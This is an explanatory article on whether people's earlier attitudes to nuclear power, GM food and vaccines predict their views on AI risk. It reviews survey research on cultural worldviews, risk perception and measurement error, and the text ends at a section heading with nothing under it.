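# Do attitudes toward earlier contested technologies predict where people stand on AI risk?

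## How one attitude can predict another, and how prediction is measured

Since the 1970s, social scientists have surveyed people about how useful, risky or welcome they find nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food, vaccines and the internet, and more recently artificial intelligence (AI). Questions about AI range from whether a person would use it to whether it might escape human control or wipe out humanity. People who argue about those last two possibilities often accuse each other of repeating an old quarrel. They claim that those who worry about AI also feared nuclear reactors and GM maize, and that the unworried also dismissed earlier dangers.

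That accusation includes the testable claim that a person's *prior technology attitude*, meaning their view of the risks and benefits of an earlier technology, predicts their view of AI. Suppose one neighbour wants more nuclear power stations, readily buys GM food, took every vaccine on offer and had a modem in 1995, while another signed petitions against a reactor, avoids GM ingredients, put off a child's vaccination and came late to the internet. If the claim holds, someone who knew only these facts could guess which neighbour worries about AI and be right much more often than chance. This wouldn't show which neighbour has the better argument, since an opinion that is easy to guess can still be correct.

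### Five opinions about AI

"Worries about AI" covers several opinions, and a person can hold one without the others. *AI evaluation* is a general judgment that AI is good or bad. *Support for use* is wanting AI to be used, either in general or for a specific task such as diagnosing disease. *Support for regulation* concerns rules and who should enforce them. *Position on pace* is whether someone wants developers to speed up, continue as they are, slow down or stop. *AI risk concern* is worry that AI will cause serious harm, up to loss of human control or human extinction.

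A programmer might use a chatbot all day, think AI is good on balance, and still want a law that restricts developers because of a small chance of catastrophe. In a survey covering AI and five other technologies, Americans' support for government regulation often had little to do with whether they expected AI to bring benefits or wanted it in use (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023, *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*).

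The wording of a question determines which opinion a study measures. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, measured AI evaluation by asking American adults whether the benefits of developing AI further outweigh the risks. They also asked, "To what extent do you oppose or support the further development of artificial intelligence?" This question comes close to measuring a position on pace, but a supporter of further development may want it next year or in twenty years.

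Averaging answers can also hide differences between respondents. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) scored perceived risk as the mean of four statements, each rated from 1 to 7. One was "AI is likely to cause human extinction"; the others concerned harm to the respondent, to people in the USA and to future generations. Someone who rates the extinction statement 1 and the other three 7 scores 5.5, as does someone who rates the extinction statement 7 and the other three 5.

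Most studies measure how people evaluate AI or whether they support its use. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) reviews earlier surveys and lists their subjects as trust, perceived risk and acceptance. The worries it mentions are lost privacy, lost jobs and weaker human oversight. A finding that an attitude toward an earlier technology predicts "attitudes toward AI" is therefore usually about liking or using AI. Researchers would need to measure views on catastrophic risk or the pace of AI development separately to show that the finding applies to them too.

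### The size of a link

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two measurements move together across people. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1, each step up in enthusiasm for nuclear power comes with a proportional step up in enthusiasm for AI. At 0 there is no straight-line relation, and below 0 people who are more enthusiastic about one technology tend to be less enthusiastic about the other. When a model has a single predictor, squaring *r* gives the variance explained, or *R²*, which is the share of the differences between people that the model accounts for. A correlation of 0.3 means an *R²* of 0.09, which leaves 91% of the differences unexplained.

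Neither number says much about the two neighbours. A more natural measure comes from ranking everyone by support for nuclear power, cutting the ranking at the median, doing the same for AI, and counting how many people land in the same half both times. If the two attitudes are jointly normal (roughly, each follows a bell curve and a straight line describes the relation between them), there is an exact answer. Finch (2019), in *Number of Sign Changes*, gives the chance that both scores lie above their averages as 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/(2π). The chance that both lie below is the same. In a normal distribution the average is also the median, so adding the two chances gives

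P(same side) = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. For *r* = 0.3 the arcsine is 0.305; dividing by π gives 0.097, and the result is 60%.

For outcomes with only two values, such as favourable and unfavourable, researchers often report the *AUC*, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen favourable respondent higher than a randomly chosen unfavourable one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. If "favourable" means the upper half of AI attitudes, the same assumptions give an AUC of 1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(*r*/√2), which follows from Finch's formula for three variables.

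| Correlation *r* | *R²* | Same side of both medians | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 56% | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 60% | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 0.73 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.83 |

A correlation of 0.3 between two attitudes can pass for a solid finding in a journal, but using one attitude to predict which side of the median a person falls on for the other would be right only about six times in ten, compared with five in ten by guessing. Being right about three people in four takes a correlation of about 0.7. These figures are approximate for real surveys, where people answer on five- or seven-point scales. They also describe only where people stand relative to each other. In a country where nearly everyone wants AI regulated, two people on opposite sides of the median can both support regulation.

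### What measurement error does

Survey answers are noisy. People misread questions, have no settled view, or tick a different box on a different day. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences between people, with noise making up the rest. Noise in either score weakens the correlation that a researcher sees:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

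Suppose attitudes to nuclear power and to AI truly correlate at 0.5, and each scale has a reliability of 0.6. The observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.6), or 0.3. At the true correlation, 67% of people would be on the same side on both issues, but the observed correlation would make it seem that only 60% are.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, put the typical reliability of a single survey question at about 0.4, compared with roughly 0.8 for a good multi-item scale. If a survey asks one such question about each technology, a true correlation of 0.5 between the attitudes will show up as 0.2. Even if the attitudes were perfectly correlated, the observed figure would be only 0.4. A weak correlation between two single questions is therefore poor evidence that the attitudes are unrelated. Answering habits can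 also inflate the correlation, because someone who agrees with every statement on a questionnaire will look consistent across topics without having consistent views.

Noise causes a subtler problem for *incremental prediction*, which is whether an old attitude improves a prediction that already uses a person's age, party or values. Researchers usually fit a model with and without the extra predictor and compare the two *R²* values. In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' data, for example, *R²* for support for regulation was 0.08 without their four value scales and 0.20 with them.

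Westfall and Yarkoni show how such comparisons can mislead. They simulated 120 summer days on which heat drove both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, producing a correlation of 0.49 between the two. Controlling for recorded temperature removed the correlation, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a correlation of 0.33. Similarly, if worldview drives both nuclear and AI attitudes, controlling for a crude measure of worldview will leave a link between them that looks independent of worldview but isn't.

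Large samples make this worse, because they make a small leftover link statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 3,000 respondents, underlying correlations of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.4, the usual test will produce a false "separate contribution" 48% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. A reliability of 0.8 lowers the rate to 16%.

Even a link that survives good controls is not evidence that one attitude caused the other. A neighbour who opposed a nuclear reactor may have learned to distrust official reassurance, and then distrusted it about AI too. Temperament or upbringing may instead have shaped both opinions. Most surveys ask about everything on one day, so they can't rule out that alarm about AI came first and turned the neighbour against reactors. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that models assuming different causal directions can fit the same answers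 equally well. This matters to campaigners because, if a common cause produces both opinions, changing someone's mind about reactors won't change their opinion on AI.

### Why old and new attitudes might go together

Research on perceived risk began as an attempt to explain why some technologies frighten people more than others. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Nine of the rating scales described the character of the risk, including how voluntary it is, how new it is, how well science understands it and whether it kills many people at once. The ratings fell along two dimensions: *dread risk*, which covers hazards that feel catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level, and *unknown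 risk*, which covers hazards that are new, delayed and poorly understood. Researchers call this way of explaining perceived risk the psychometric account.

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the earlier study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. They found much the same order of risks and the same two dimensions, but dread now counted for more. On a scale where the least risky item is set at 10, participants rated nuclear power 64 on average, motor vehicles 50 and vaccinations 20, although cars kill and injure far more people each year than nuclear power does.

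Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) presented this kind of research as a basis for anticipating how the public will respond to hazards. An AI system that might escape control seems likely to rate high on dread, because the people exposed to it could not protect themselves by skill or care and the harm could be enormous. It is also new and poorly understood, which would place it high on unknown risk. But this form of the psychometric account compares technologies by their average ratings, while the claim about the two neighbours concerns differences between people. Everyone could dread both AI and nuclear power more than bicycles, even if people's dread of AI had no correlation with their dread of nuclear power.

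Any explanation of why the same people might fear both an earlier technology and AI has to involve something that differs from person to person. Demographics are the simplest candidate. If older people and those with less schooling are warier of both nuclear reactors and chatbots, the two attitudes will correlate across the whole population. If demographics fully explain that correlation, it should disappear among people of the same age, sex, income and education.

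A general disposition toward technology would produce a different pattern of correlations. *Techno-skepticism* means general discomfort with new technology and distrust of those who develop it, and researchers measure it without naming any one technology. If it explains why one attitude predicts another, attitudes to all technologies, including the internet and vaccines, should correlate with each other in the same direction and at roughly similar strength. A techno-skepticism scale should then predict views of AI at least as well as a question about nuclear power does, and adding the nuclear question to a model that already includes the scale should not improve the prediction.

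Many people know little about how a reactor or a language model works, and may instead judge the companies, scientists and agencies in charge. Attitudes would then cluster by who runs the technology. Distrust of large firms, for example, might link attitudes toward GM food and AI more strongly than it links either to attitudes toward a publicly run vaccination programme. Trust in institutions could also make a person's opinions on AI differ from one another, since someone who distrusts both the AI companies and the government may want AI slowed but still reject a regulator. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* usefully tests trust in institutions and trust in AI as separate predictors of support for regulation.

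If people rely on party cues, taking their views from the politicians and commentators on their own side, their attitudes toward two technologies will not be linked until the parties have divided over both. The link should appear first among people who follow politics closely, and it could reverse if the parties switched positions on one of the technologies. Attitudes toward a technology that never became a partisan issue would not predict attitudes toward AI.

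More than one of these may apply to the same person. Palm and colleagues found that concern about AI varied with trust in science, experience with chatbots such as ChatGPT, a preference for precaution over unrestricted innovation, and demographics.

The remaining explanation, shared worldview, comes with the most developed theory. In *Risk and Culture* (1982) the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people notice the dangers that fit their idea of a good society and overlook the ones that would embarrass it. Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, describes how he and his collaborators turned the idea into a survey measure with two axes:

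- *Individualism versus communitarianism* concerns whether people should fend for themselves or look after one another through collective institutions. A sample item from the individualist end is "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives."
- *Hierarchy versus egalitarianism* concerns whether goods, offices and duties should follow rank and social role. A sample item from the hierarchical end is "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country."

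A person's *cultural worldview* is the pair of scores. Short versions use six items per axis, three for each end, which helps to cancel out the habit of agreeing with everything. Kahan reports reliabilities of 0.76 and 0.84. Wildavsky's student Karl Dake had earlier used a separate scale for each outlook. Those scales often had poor reliability, and one person could score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, a combination for which the theory makes no prediction.

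The theory predicts that individualists will discount technological risks if acknowledging them would lead to restrictions on commerce and industry. Hierarchists should discount them too, because warnings about these risks imply that the people in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians and communitarians, who see industry as a source of unjust inequality, should find the same warnings easy to believe. *Cultural cognition* is the hypothesis that people form beliefs about risk that fit the values of the group they identify with.

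The two neighbours' opinions on nuclear power and AI will therefore go together only to the extent that both technologies carry the same meaning for the same camps. The link should shrink once a researcher controls for the two worldview scores, and it could turn negative for a technology that egalitarians come to see as promoting equality. The theory does not predict which meaning a technology will acquire. Kahan, following Douglas, treats that as a matter of local history, and suspects that his own items, written for Americans, would perform poorly elsewhere. Because this makes it easy to fit the theory to results after the fact, the fairest tests use technologies on which the camps formed long ago, and researchers have repeatedly tested the theory on nuclear power.

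## Nuclear power and the study of worldviews

American elites had argued about nuclear power for years before anyone tried to measure worldviews with a questionnaire. *Nuclear Cognition*, an essay from the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, traces the dispute to the 1960s, when elite opinion began to divide by worldview. In its account, egalitarians joined the anti-nuclear side, and the public followed its leaders. If worldview shapes how people see any technology, it should shape how they see nuclear power.

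In *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, Rothman and Lichter (1987) surveyed groups of American leaders, suspecting that some of their worry about new technology was really a criticism of American society. They scored each person on liberalism and alienation. Across groups ranging from the military to the liberal media, the two scores together explained more than 40% of the variance in how risky people thought nuclear plants were. That is a correlation of about 0.63, at which 72% of people would be on the same side of the median for both the combined score and perceived risk.

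The general public has proved much harder to predict.

### How much a worldview explains

In *Orienting Dispositions in the Perception of Risk*, Dake (1991) had Americans fill in his worldview scales and rate their concern about 36 problems facing society. *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions* (Lord, 2018), a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, summarises the results. Egalitarians were more concerned about "dangers associated with nuclear energy", hierarchists about "decline in moral values" and individualists about "federal overregulation". Worldview also predicted concern better than personality or political orientation did. But Dake published only the statistically significant correlations, so his results don't show how well the scales predict concern about a typical problem.

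Peters and Slovic then added feelings to the model in *The Role of Affect and Worldviews as Orienting Dispositions* (1996). They report that worldviews and people's feelings about the images they associated with nuclear power both strongly predicted perceived risk and support for the technology. Each improved the prediction when the other was already in the model. The two were also related, since people with different worldviews associated different images with nuclear power.

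The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg thought all of this was overstated. In *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (1998), he re-examined the coefficients from Peters and Slovic's large national survey. Their egalitarian scale correlated at −0.22, −0.10, −0.01 and 0.02 with four concerns about technology, a relationship they had described as strong. Across all the concerns in the survey, no worldview scale explained more than 4% of the variance on average, and for health risks none explained more than about 2%. These averages count against the broader idea that worldview is a good predictor of what a person fears, but they cover many hazards besides nuclear power, so they don't contradict what Peters and Slovic found about nuclear power itself.

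Sjöberg also gave Dake's original scales to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. They rated Dake's 36 concerns and then judged the size of 51 technological and environmental risks from 0 (non-existent) to 100 (extremely large). The table gives the average share of variance that each set of predictors explained.

| Predictors | Concerns about society | Risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
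| Dake's three worldview scales | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| Political attitudes | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| Trust | 23.1% | 2.6% |
| Trust, general dissatisfaction and sensitivity | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| The same, plus worldview | 39.5% | 48.7% |

The pattern of correlations matched Dake's closely. Egalitarianism, for instance, correlated at 0.36 with concern about the dangers of technology and at 0.59 with concern about racial injustice. But on average the scales explained little, with an *R²* of 3.4%. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.18, at which 56% of people fall on the same side of both medians. Even this may be an overestimate, because three predictors and 141 respondents will produce an *R²* of about 2% from noise alone unless the analyst corrects for it. In Fresno, Rothman and Lichter's political scales and two other measures of political attitude together explained only 4.9% of the variance in concern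 about nuclear energy.

Defenders of cultural theory had two replies. One was that averages are unfair because a theory about contested risks shouldn't be judged on hazards that nobody argues about. This is reasonable in principle, but in Sjöberg's data worldview explained the technology items no better than the average item. It best explained concerns about poverty, racial injustice, civil liberties, civil disobedience and the concentration of power, which are close to what the worldview scales ask about.

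The other reply was that better scales would find stronger links. Sjöberg answered that correcting for unreliable worldview scales raises the typical European figure only from 5% to 7%, which is about 5% divided by a reliability of 0.7. But the risk ratings are noisy too, because each is a single question. With the reliability of 0.4 that Westfall and Yarkoni give for such questions, the corrected figure would be 5% ÷ (0.7 × 0.4), or about 18%, which implies a true correlation of about 0.4. That is well below what the theory's supporters hoped for, but it is hard to reconcile with Sjöberg's verdict that cultural theory "simply is wrong". His sample may also have hidden some of the effect. Most of these churchgoers were college graduates and about 60% called themselves liberal, so their worldviews probably varied less than those of Americans in general, and much less than those of generals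 and newspaper editors.

The most striking number in the table comes from "sensitivity", a person's average rating of all the *other* items, rather than from worldview. Adding sensitivity to the model raises the explained share of variance in a typical risk rating to almost half. People who rated fifty other hazards as serious usually rated the fifty-first as serious too. If every pair of hazards were equally correlated, and sensitivity accounted for nearly all the explained variance, the correlation between any two hazards would be almost 0.5. That is far stronger than the link between worldview and any one risk, and it is the sort of link needed for attitudes toward earlier technologies to predict attitudes toward AI risk.

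The same result would also appear if some people tend to give high ratings whatever the risk. Sjöberg attributes it partly to how people use the scale, and his respondents rated all 51 risks in the same format. National trends hint that more than scale use is involved. The National Science Foundation's *Public Attitudes about Specific S&T Issues* notes that the shares of Americans who see great danger in nuclear power stations, GM crops and pollution have moved in parallel over the years, and suggests that people's answers partly reflect a general level of concern about science-related risks. However, national trends can't show whether the same individuals hold all these worries.

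### The scales abroad, and an experiment that failed

Across seventeen studies that used Dake's scales or variants of them, the average correlation with perceived environmental risk was 0.20 for egalitarianism, −0.13 for individualism and −0.08 for hierarchy, according to a meta-analysis that Lord cites. Cultural theory predicts these directions. In a national survey in France, however, individualism was significantly related to only one of thirteen hazards, city crime.

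Measures of worldviews can be less reliable outside the United States. In *Navigating the Cultural Maze*, Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues (2024) gave the same twelve statements to 558 people in Arkansas and 1,374 in Seoul. The three statements about hierarchy, such as "Society is in trouble because people do not obey those in authority", had an acceptable reliability of 0.68 in Arkansas but only 0.36 in Seoul, where agreement with one was a poor predictor of agreement with the others. The individualism statements were equally reliable in both places, but individualists were less concerned about the environment than other people in Arkansas and more concerned in Seoul. A finding that "individualists accept technological risk" may therefore hold only for Americans.

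Lord set out to build scales that work in Britain and then test whether worldview causes risk perception, which correlations can't establish. He developed the scales in a nationally representative survey of 1,533 people, and the scales predicted perceived risks broadly as expected. To test whether changing people's worldviews would also change their fears, he divided 594 participants into two groups. One group was reminded of their own mortality, on the theory that thinking about death makes people hold more tightly to cultural values, and then read material that promoted egalitarian values. The other group served as a control.

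The groups did not differ in perceived risks or in their scores on the worldview scales. The treatment had failed to make participants more egalitarian, so the experiment did not test the theory. It does suggest that a worldview is hard to shift with a short text, and that changing opinions about a technology that way would therefore be hard too.

### White men and everyone else

Another line of research began with the repeated survey finding that American women rated risks higher than men did. In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) divided a national sample by race as well as gender, with 1,275 white and 214 non-white respondents. White women saw much more risk than white men, but non-white women and men gave similar answers. White men rated risks lower than the other three groups did, a pattern researchers came to call the "white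 male effect".

*Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) attributes white men's lower perception of risk primarily to the 30% of them who judged risks to be extremely low; most white men were not especially fearless. According to Times Higher Education's *Reasons to be fearful*, this 30% trusted institutions and authorities, and were more likely to reject the statements that the world needs a more equal distribution of wealth and that the public should vote on issues such as nuclear power.

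Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) argue in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* that none of the usual explanations fully accounts for gender and race gaps in perceived risk. Ignorance of the science can't be the reason, because the gaps persist among people with the same education, and the gender gap appears even among scientists who assess risks for a living. Women's role as caregivers wouldn't explain why African-American men answer much as women do. Feeling politically powerless explains part of the difference, but gender and race still predict perceived risk after researchers control for it.

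Their alternative is *identity-protective cognition*, the tendency to accept or dismiss claims about danger in whatever way protects one's standing in a group. It also offers a psychological answer to the anthropologist Åsa Boholm's complaint that cultural theory explains beliefs by how they support a way of life, but not how people come to hold them. In Kahan and colleagues' account, men in a hierarchical and individualistic community earn status by running businesses and factories, so they have a personal stake in doubting that industry is dangerous.

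In a study of 1,800 people, race and gender affected perceived risk only in combination with particular worldviews. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, a post from Kahan's research group, reports that white men who are both hierarchical and individualistic make up less than a sixth of the population. Once the analysis accounts for their extreme scepticism about environmental risks, the white male effect disappears from the rest of the sample.

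The post also predicts that bold people will be relaxed about every hazard, whereas people protecting an identity will be *more* worried than others when the hazard is regulation itself or a private activity that threatens their status. The group reports finding this reversal in new survey data. It would mean that being calm about reactors is not evidence of general boldness, and that the same person could be alarmed by a new technology that threatened their identity or status.

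A gender gap also appeared in a survey of Americans' views on AI, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, reported in 2019. *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of their report, found that men were more supportive of developing AI than women, even after adjusting for age, education, income, party and programming experience. Zhang and Dafoe cited earlier findings that American women were more likely than men to oppose new nuclear plants and to think GM food unsafe, and suggested that women's greater distrust of technology might explain all three gaps.

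It might, but three gaps in the same direction are weak evidence, because the women who oppose reactors may not be the women who oppose AI. Party differences suggest the opposite relationship between nuclear and AI attitudes. In the same regression, Democrats supported AI more than Republicans did, although Democrats have long supported nuclear power less. The 2021 survey on AI and five other technologies measured worldview directly.

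### Who counts as an expert

Identity might also determine whom people believe. *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2011) tested this on 1,500 American adults with three topics: climate change, the burial of nuclear waste and laws that let people carry concealed handguns.

They first scored participants on the two worldview axes. Participants then imagined that a friend wanted to read a book on the topic and had asked whether its author was a real expert. For nuclear waste, the author was a fictional professor of nuclear engineering who had degrees and posts at leading universities and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Everyone saw the same credentials, but each participant was randomly assigned an extract in which he wrote either that deep underground storage was safe or that it would endanger people and the environment. Participants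 rated how far they agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

The extract made a large difference to whether people accepted an author as an expert, so they were not judging by qualifications alone. When the climate author warned of high risk, hierarchical individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept him as an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, they were over 50 points more likely to accept him. On nuclear waste the groups split in the same directions, but by only about 20 to 30 points.

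Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman also asked participants what most experts believe. The two groups had different impressions of the scientific consensus, and neither group's were consistently closer to the National Academy of Sciences' positions. Hierarchical individualists tended to underestimate scientists' agreement on climate change, and egalitarian communitarians tended to underestimate it on the safety of burying nuclear waste. The researchers conclude that people on both sides form a biased impression of expert opinion because they notice and remember experts who agree with their group and dismiss those who don't.

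Lord describes a related experiment on nanotechnology, which most people had hardly heard of. Kahan and several colleagues gave some participants balanced information about its risks and benefits and gave others only a definition. Among those given only the definition, perceived risk did not differ by worldview. Among those given the balanced information, egalitarian communitarians saw the most risk and hierarchical individualists the least. This old division appeared within minutes, without prompting from politicians or campaigners.

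### Motivated reasoning or different starting beliefs

In both experiments, people seem to interpret evidence to suit their group. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that designs of this kind can't establish that. Experimenters can randomly assign information but not worldviews, and people with different worldviews already hold different beliefs about the facts. Those beliefs alone could produce the results.

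A worked example shows how. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that deep burial is safe, and thinks it as likely as not that the author is a genuine expert. She assumes that a genuine expert gets a question like this right nine times in ten, while an impostor is right half the time. She would then expect a genuine expert to call burial safe with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and an impostor to do so with probability 0.5. If the author does call it safe, Bayes' rule puts the chance that he is genuine at 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.5), or 60%. If he calls it dangerous, the chance is 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5), or 34%. A second reader, who is 80% sure that burial is *dangerous*, reaches the same two figures the other way round.

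So these readers disagree by about 25 percentage points over whether a man with impeccable credentials is an expert, and neither has been unreasonable. One reader's probability is not the same as a share of survey respondents, but the example reproduces the pattern in the data without any loyalty to a group. The gap also widens as convictions get firmer. If the readers were 95% sure, they would differ by about 41 points. That could be why climate change divided the participants more than nuclear waste did.

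The nanotechnology result is harder to explain this way, since few participants had prior beliefs about nanotechnology. But they did have beliefs about industry, regulators and earlier inventions. Someone who thinks companies usually hide dangers will read a balanced list of risks and benefits differently from someone who doesn't.

Asking people beforehand what they believe about the issue, and comparing those who start from the same point, is only a limited remedy. A single question measures prior belief imperfectly, so controlling for the answer removes only some of that belief's influence, as with the heat ratings in Westfall and Yarkoni's ice cream example. The prior belief may also be the product of earlier motivated reasoning, in which case controlling for it would remove part of what is being studied.

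The expert-rating experiment is consistent with both accounts, but they imply different approaches to communicating AI risk. If a nuclear enthusiast dismisses a scientist's warning about AI because it offends his group, a messenger from his own side might persuade him. If he dismisses it because he believes earlier warnings about technology proved false, he needs a reason to think this case is different, and changing the messenger won't provide one.

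### Scientists on nuclear waste

People who know the subject are also divided. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, particularly nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and more environmental risk overall.

Differences in knowledge could explain some of this. Biologists know more about what radiation does to tissue, and engineers know more about how to contain it. But the fields also differed in their values. Life scientists objected more strongly to imposing risks on people without their consent and wanted stricter environmental management. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state and local government saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than those who worked as business consultants,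 for federal organisations or in private laboratories.

The survey doesn't show whether working for a nuclear contractor makes people comfortable with reactors or whether people who are already comfortable with reactors are more likely to apply for the job. Slovic (1999) argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that worldviews, ideologies and values influence scientists' views of risk as they do the public's, particularly when scientists are working at the limits of their expertise. No one can observe how waste will behave underground thousands of years from now. AI researchers also disagree about the dangers of AI, on questions at least as far from direct observation.

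### Nuclear opinion in the age of data centres

Whether attitudes toward nuclear power can predict attitudes toward AI depends partly on how stable they are, and American opinion has changed considerably. Gallup asks whether people favour "nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity". Support peaked at 62% in 2010, before the Fukushima accident in Japan, and was 49% in 2019. Gallup (2025) put it at 61% in *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*

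Pew Research Center (2025), in *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020*, asked instead about building more nuclear plants and found 59% in favour, up from 43% in 2020. Majorities of both parties now support it, with 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats in favour. The gender gap is wider than the party gap. In recent Pew surveys, about seven in ten men but fewer than half of women have favoured more plants.

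AI might seem to explain the recovery, because data centres need enormous amounts of electricity and technology companies have been signing contracts for nuclear power. In September 2024, for example, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor to be restarted at Three Mile Island. This demand could plausibly raise support for nuclear power by making energy seem scarce. The Breakthrough Institute argues that long-term swings in support follow people's sense that energy is scarce more than their worries about pollution, climate change or even the dangers of reactors.

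The dates don't fit very well, however. Support in Pew's surveys had already reached 57% by 2023, the year before the Microsoft deal, and has risen by only two points since. Demand from data centres may still be helping to sustain that support. The increase also makes nuclear attitudes harder to use as a predictor. Many Americans who now want more reactors, including a large number of Democrats, would have opposed them in 2020, and a survey that records only their present view will not distinguish them from lifelong supporters.

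## Genetically modified food and the role of knowledge

GM food is a good test of two assumptions that the long dispute over nuclear power encourages: that contested technologies divide people by party, and that the arguments would fade if people knew more science.

In Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights* (2016), 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats considered GM foods worse for health than other foods, and 16% of each party cared a great deal about the issue. Income made no difference to these beliefs, and men and women differed only modestly. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, likewise found no reliable link between willingness to eat GM food and political or religious identity, using 2006 data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults.

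*Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott et al., 2016) cites a 2015 Pew survey in which 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. This gap was wider than on any other issue in the survey, including climate change and evolution.

Pew's 2016 survey suggests less concern, with 48% saying GM foods were no different for health from other foods and 10% saying they were better. But because the question compared GM foods with other foods, someone who doubts that any supermarket food is safe could still answer "no different". Many people also didn't realise how far scientists agree. Only 14% thought almost all scientists consider GM food safe, and another 28% thought more than half do.

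### Why worldview explains so little

De Witt, Osseweijer and Pierce (2017), in *Understanding public perceptions of biotechnology*, report that researchers found only mild differences in attitudes to GM food between people with different cultural worldviews. Cultural theory implies that egalitarians should fear GM seed and individualists should defend it, because large companies sell it. De Witt and colleagues attribute the mild differences to Kahan's questionnaire, which covers how society should be organised but almost never nature or God. Objections to GM food often concern tampering with nature, and both conservatives and progressives raise them.

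People on the left and right may oppose genetically modified (GM) food for different reasons. Scott et al. suggest that people on the left feel connected to nature, while people on the right see it as God's creation and feel responsible for looking after it. This difference matters for predicting views of AI. Someone who opposes GM maize because they object to scientists "playing God" could easily extend the objection to machines that think, while someone who opposes it because they want wild plants left alone has less reason to.

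### Opposition that no benefit would change

In 2013, Scott et al. asked a sample of Americans, representative by age, gender and income, whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Of the 803 people who answered consistently, 64% were opposed, and 71% of them wanted it prohibited regardless. These "absolutists" made up 46% of the sample.

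Someone who opposes a technology because of its estimated risk should change their mind if the estimate falls far enough or the benefit is large enough. Suppose a woman thinks a new crop has a 5% chance of doing harm, and she rates that harm at 100 and the crop's benefits at 2 on the same scale. The expected harm is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so she opposes the crop. She should change her mind if evidence lowers her estimate below 2%, or if she rates the benefits above 5, as she might for "golden rice", a GM crop meant to prevent vitamin A deficiency among the poor.

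A moral objection has no such threshold. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to move genes between species needn't have any view about how likely harm is. If a toxicologist convinces them that the crop is safe, they can still want it banned.

Absolutists also reported more disgust than other participants. Participants read short scenarios, such as one about a woman eating tomatoes with added genes that keep them fresh, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Anger did not distinguish absolutists from other opponents once the analysis included disgust. The pattern reversed for fishing methods that kill dolphins, where anger distinguished the absolutists.

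*No Absolutism Here* (2016), a reply in the same journal, argues that these opponents do care about harm. In its reanalysis, perceived risk explained 30 times as much of the variance in the absolutists' moral judgments as disgust did. The original team rejects that figure, but in its own model predicting support for legal restrictions, the standardised coefficient was also larger for perceived risk (0.55) than for disgust (0.12).

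The wording of the question is another reason for doubt. It asks people to imagine minor risks and great benefits, but someone convinced that GM food is poisonous may not be able to set that belief aside. A better test is to give people arguments for GM food and see who changes their mind. In a pilot study, Scott et al. had online workers rate ten such arguments, including the prevention of blindness and hunger, either before or after answering the same questions. Of those who read the arguments first, 29% were absolutists, compared with 35% of those who read them afterwards.

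That difference was not statistically significant, but the study, with 337 people in roughly equal groups, was too small to rule out a useful effect. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 16 percentage points to a rise of 4.

Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States*, found that even higher shares of opponents wanted a ban whatever the consequences: 81% in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France. The data date from 2019 or earlier, because the team presented matching figures that year in a talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*. According to the talk's full title, this opposition "responds specifically to moral countering", which would mean that ethical arguments can shift people who are not swayed by safety arguments.

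### What opponents know and what they think they know

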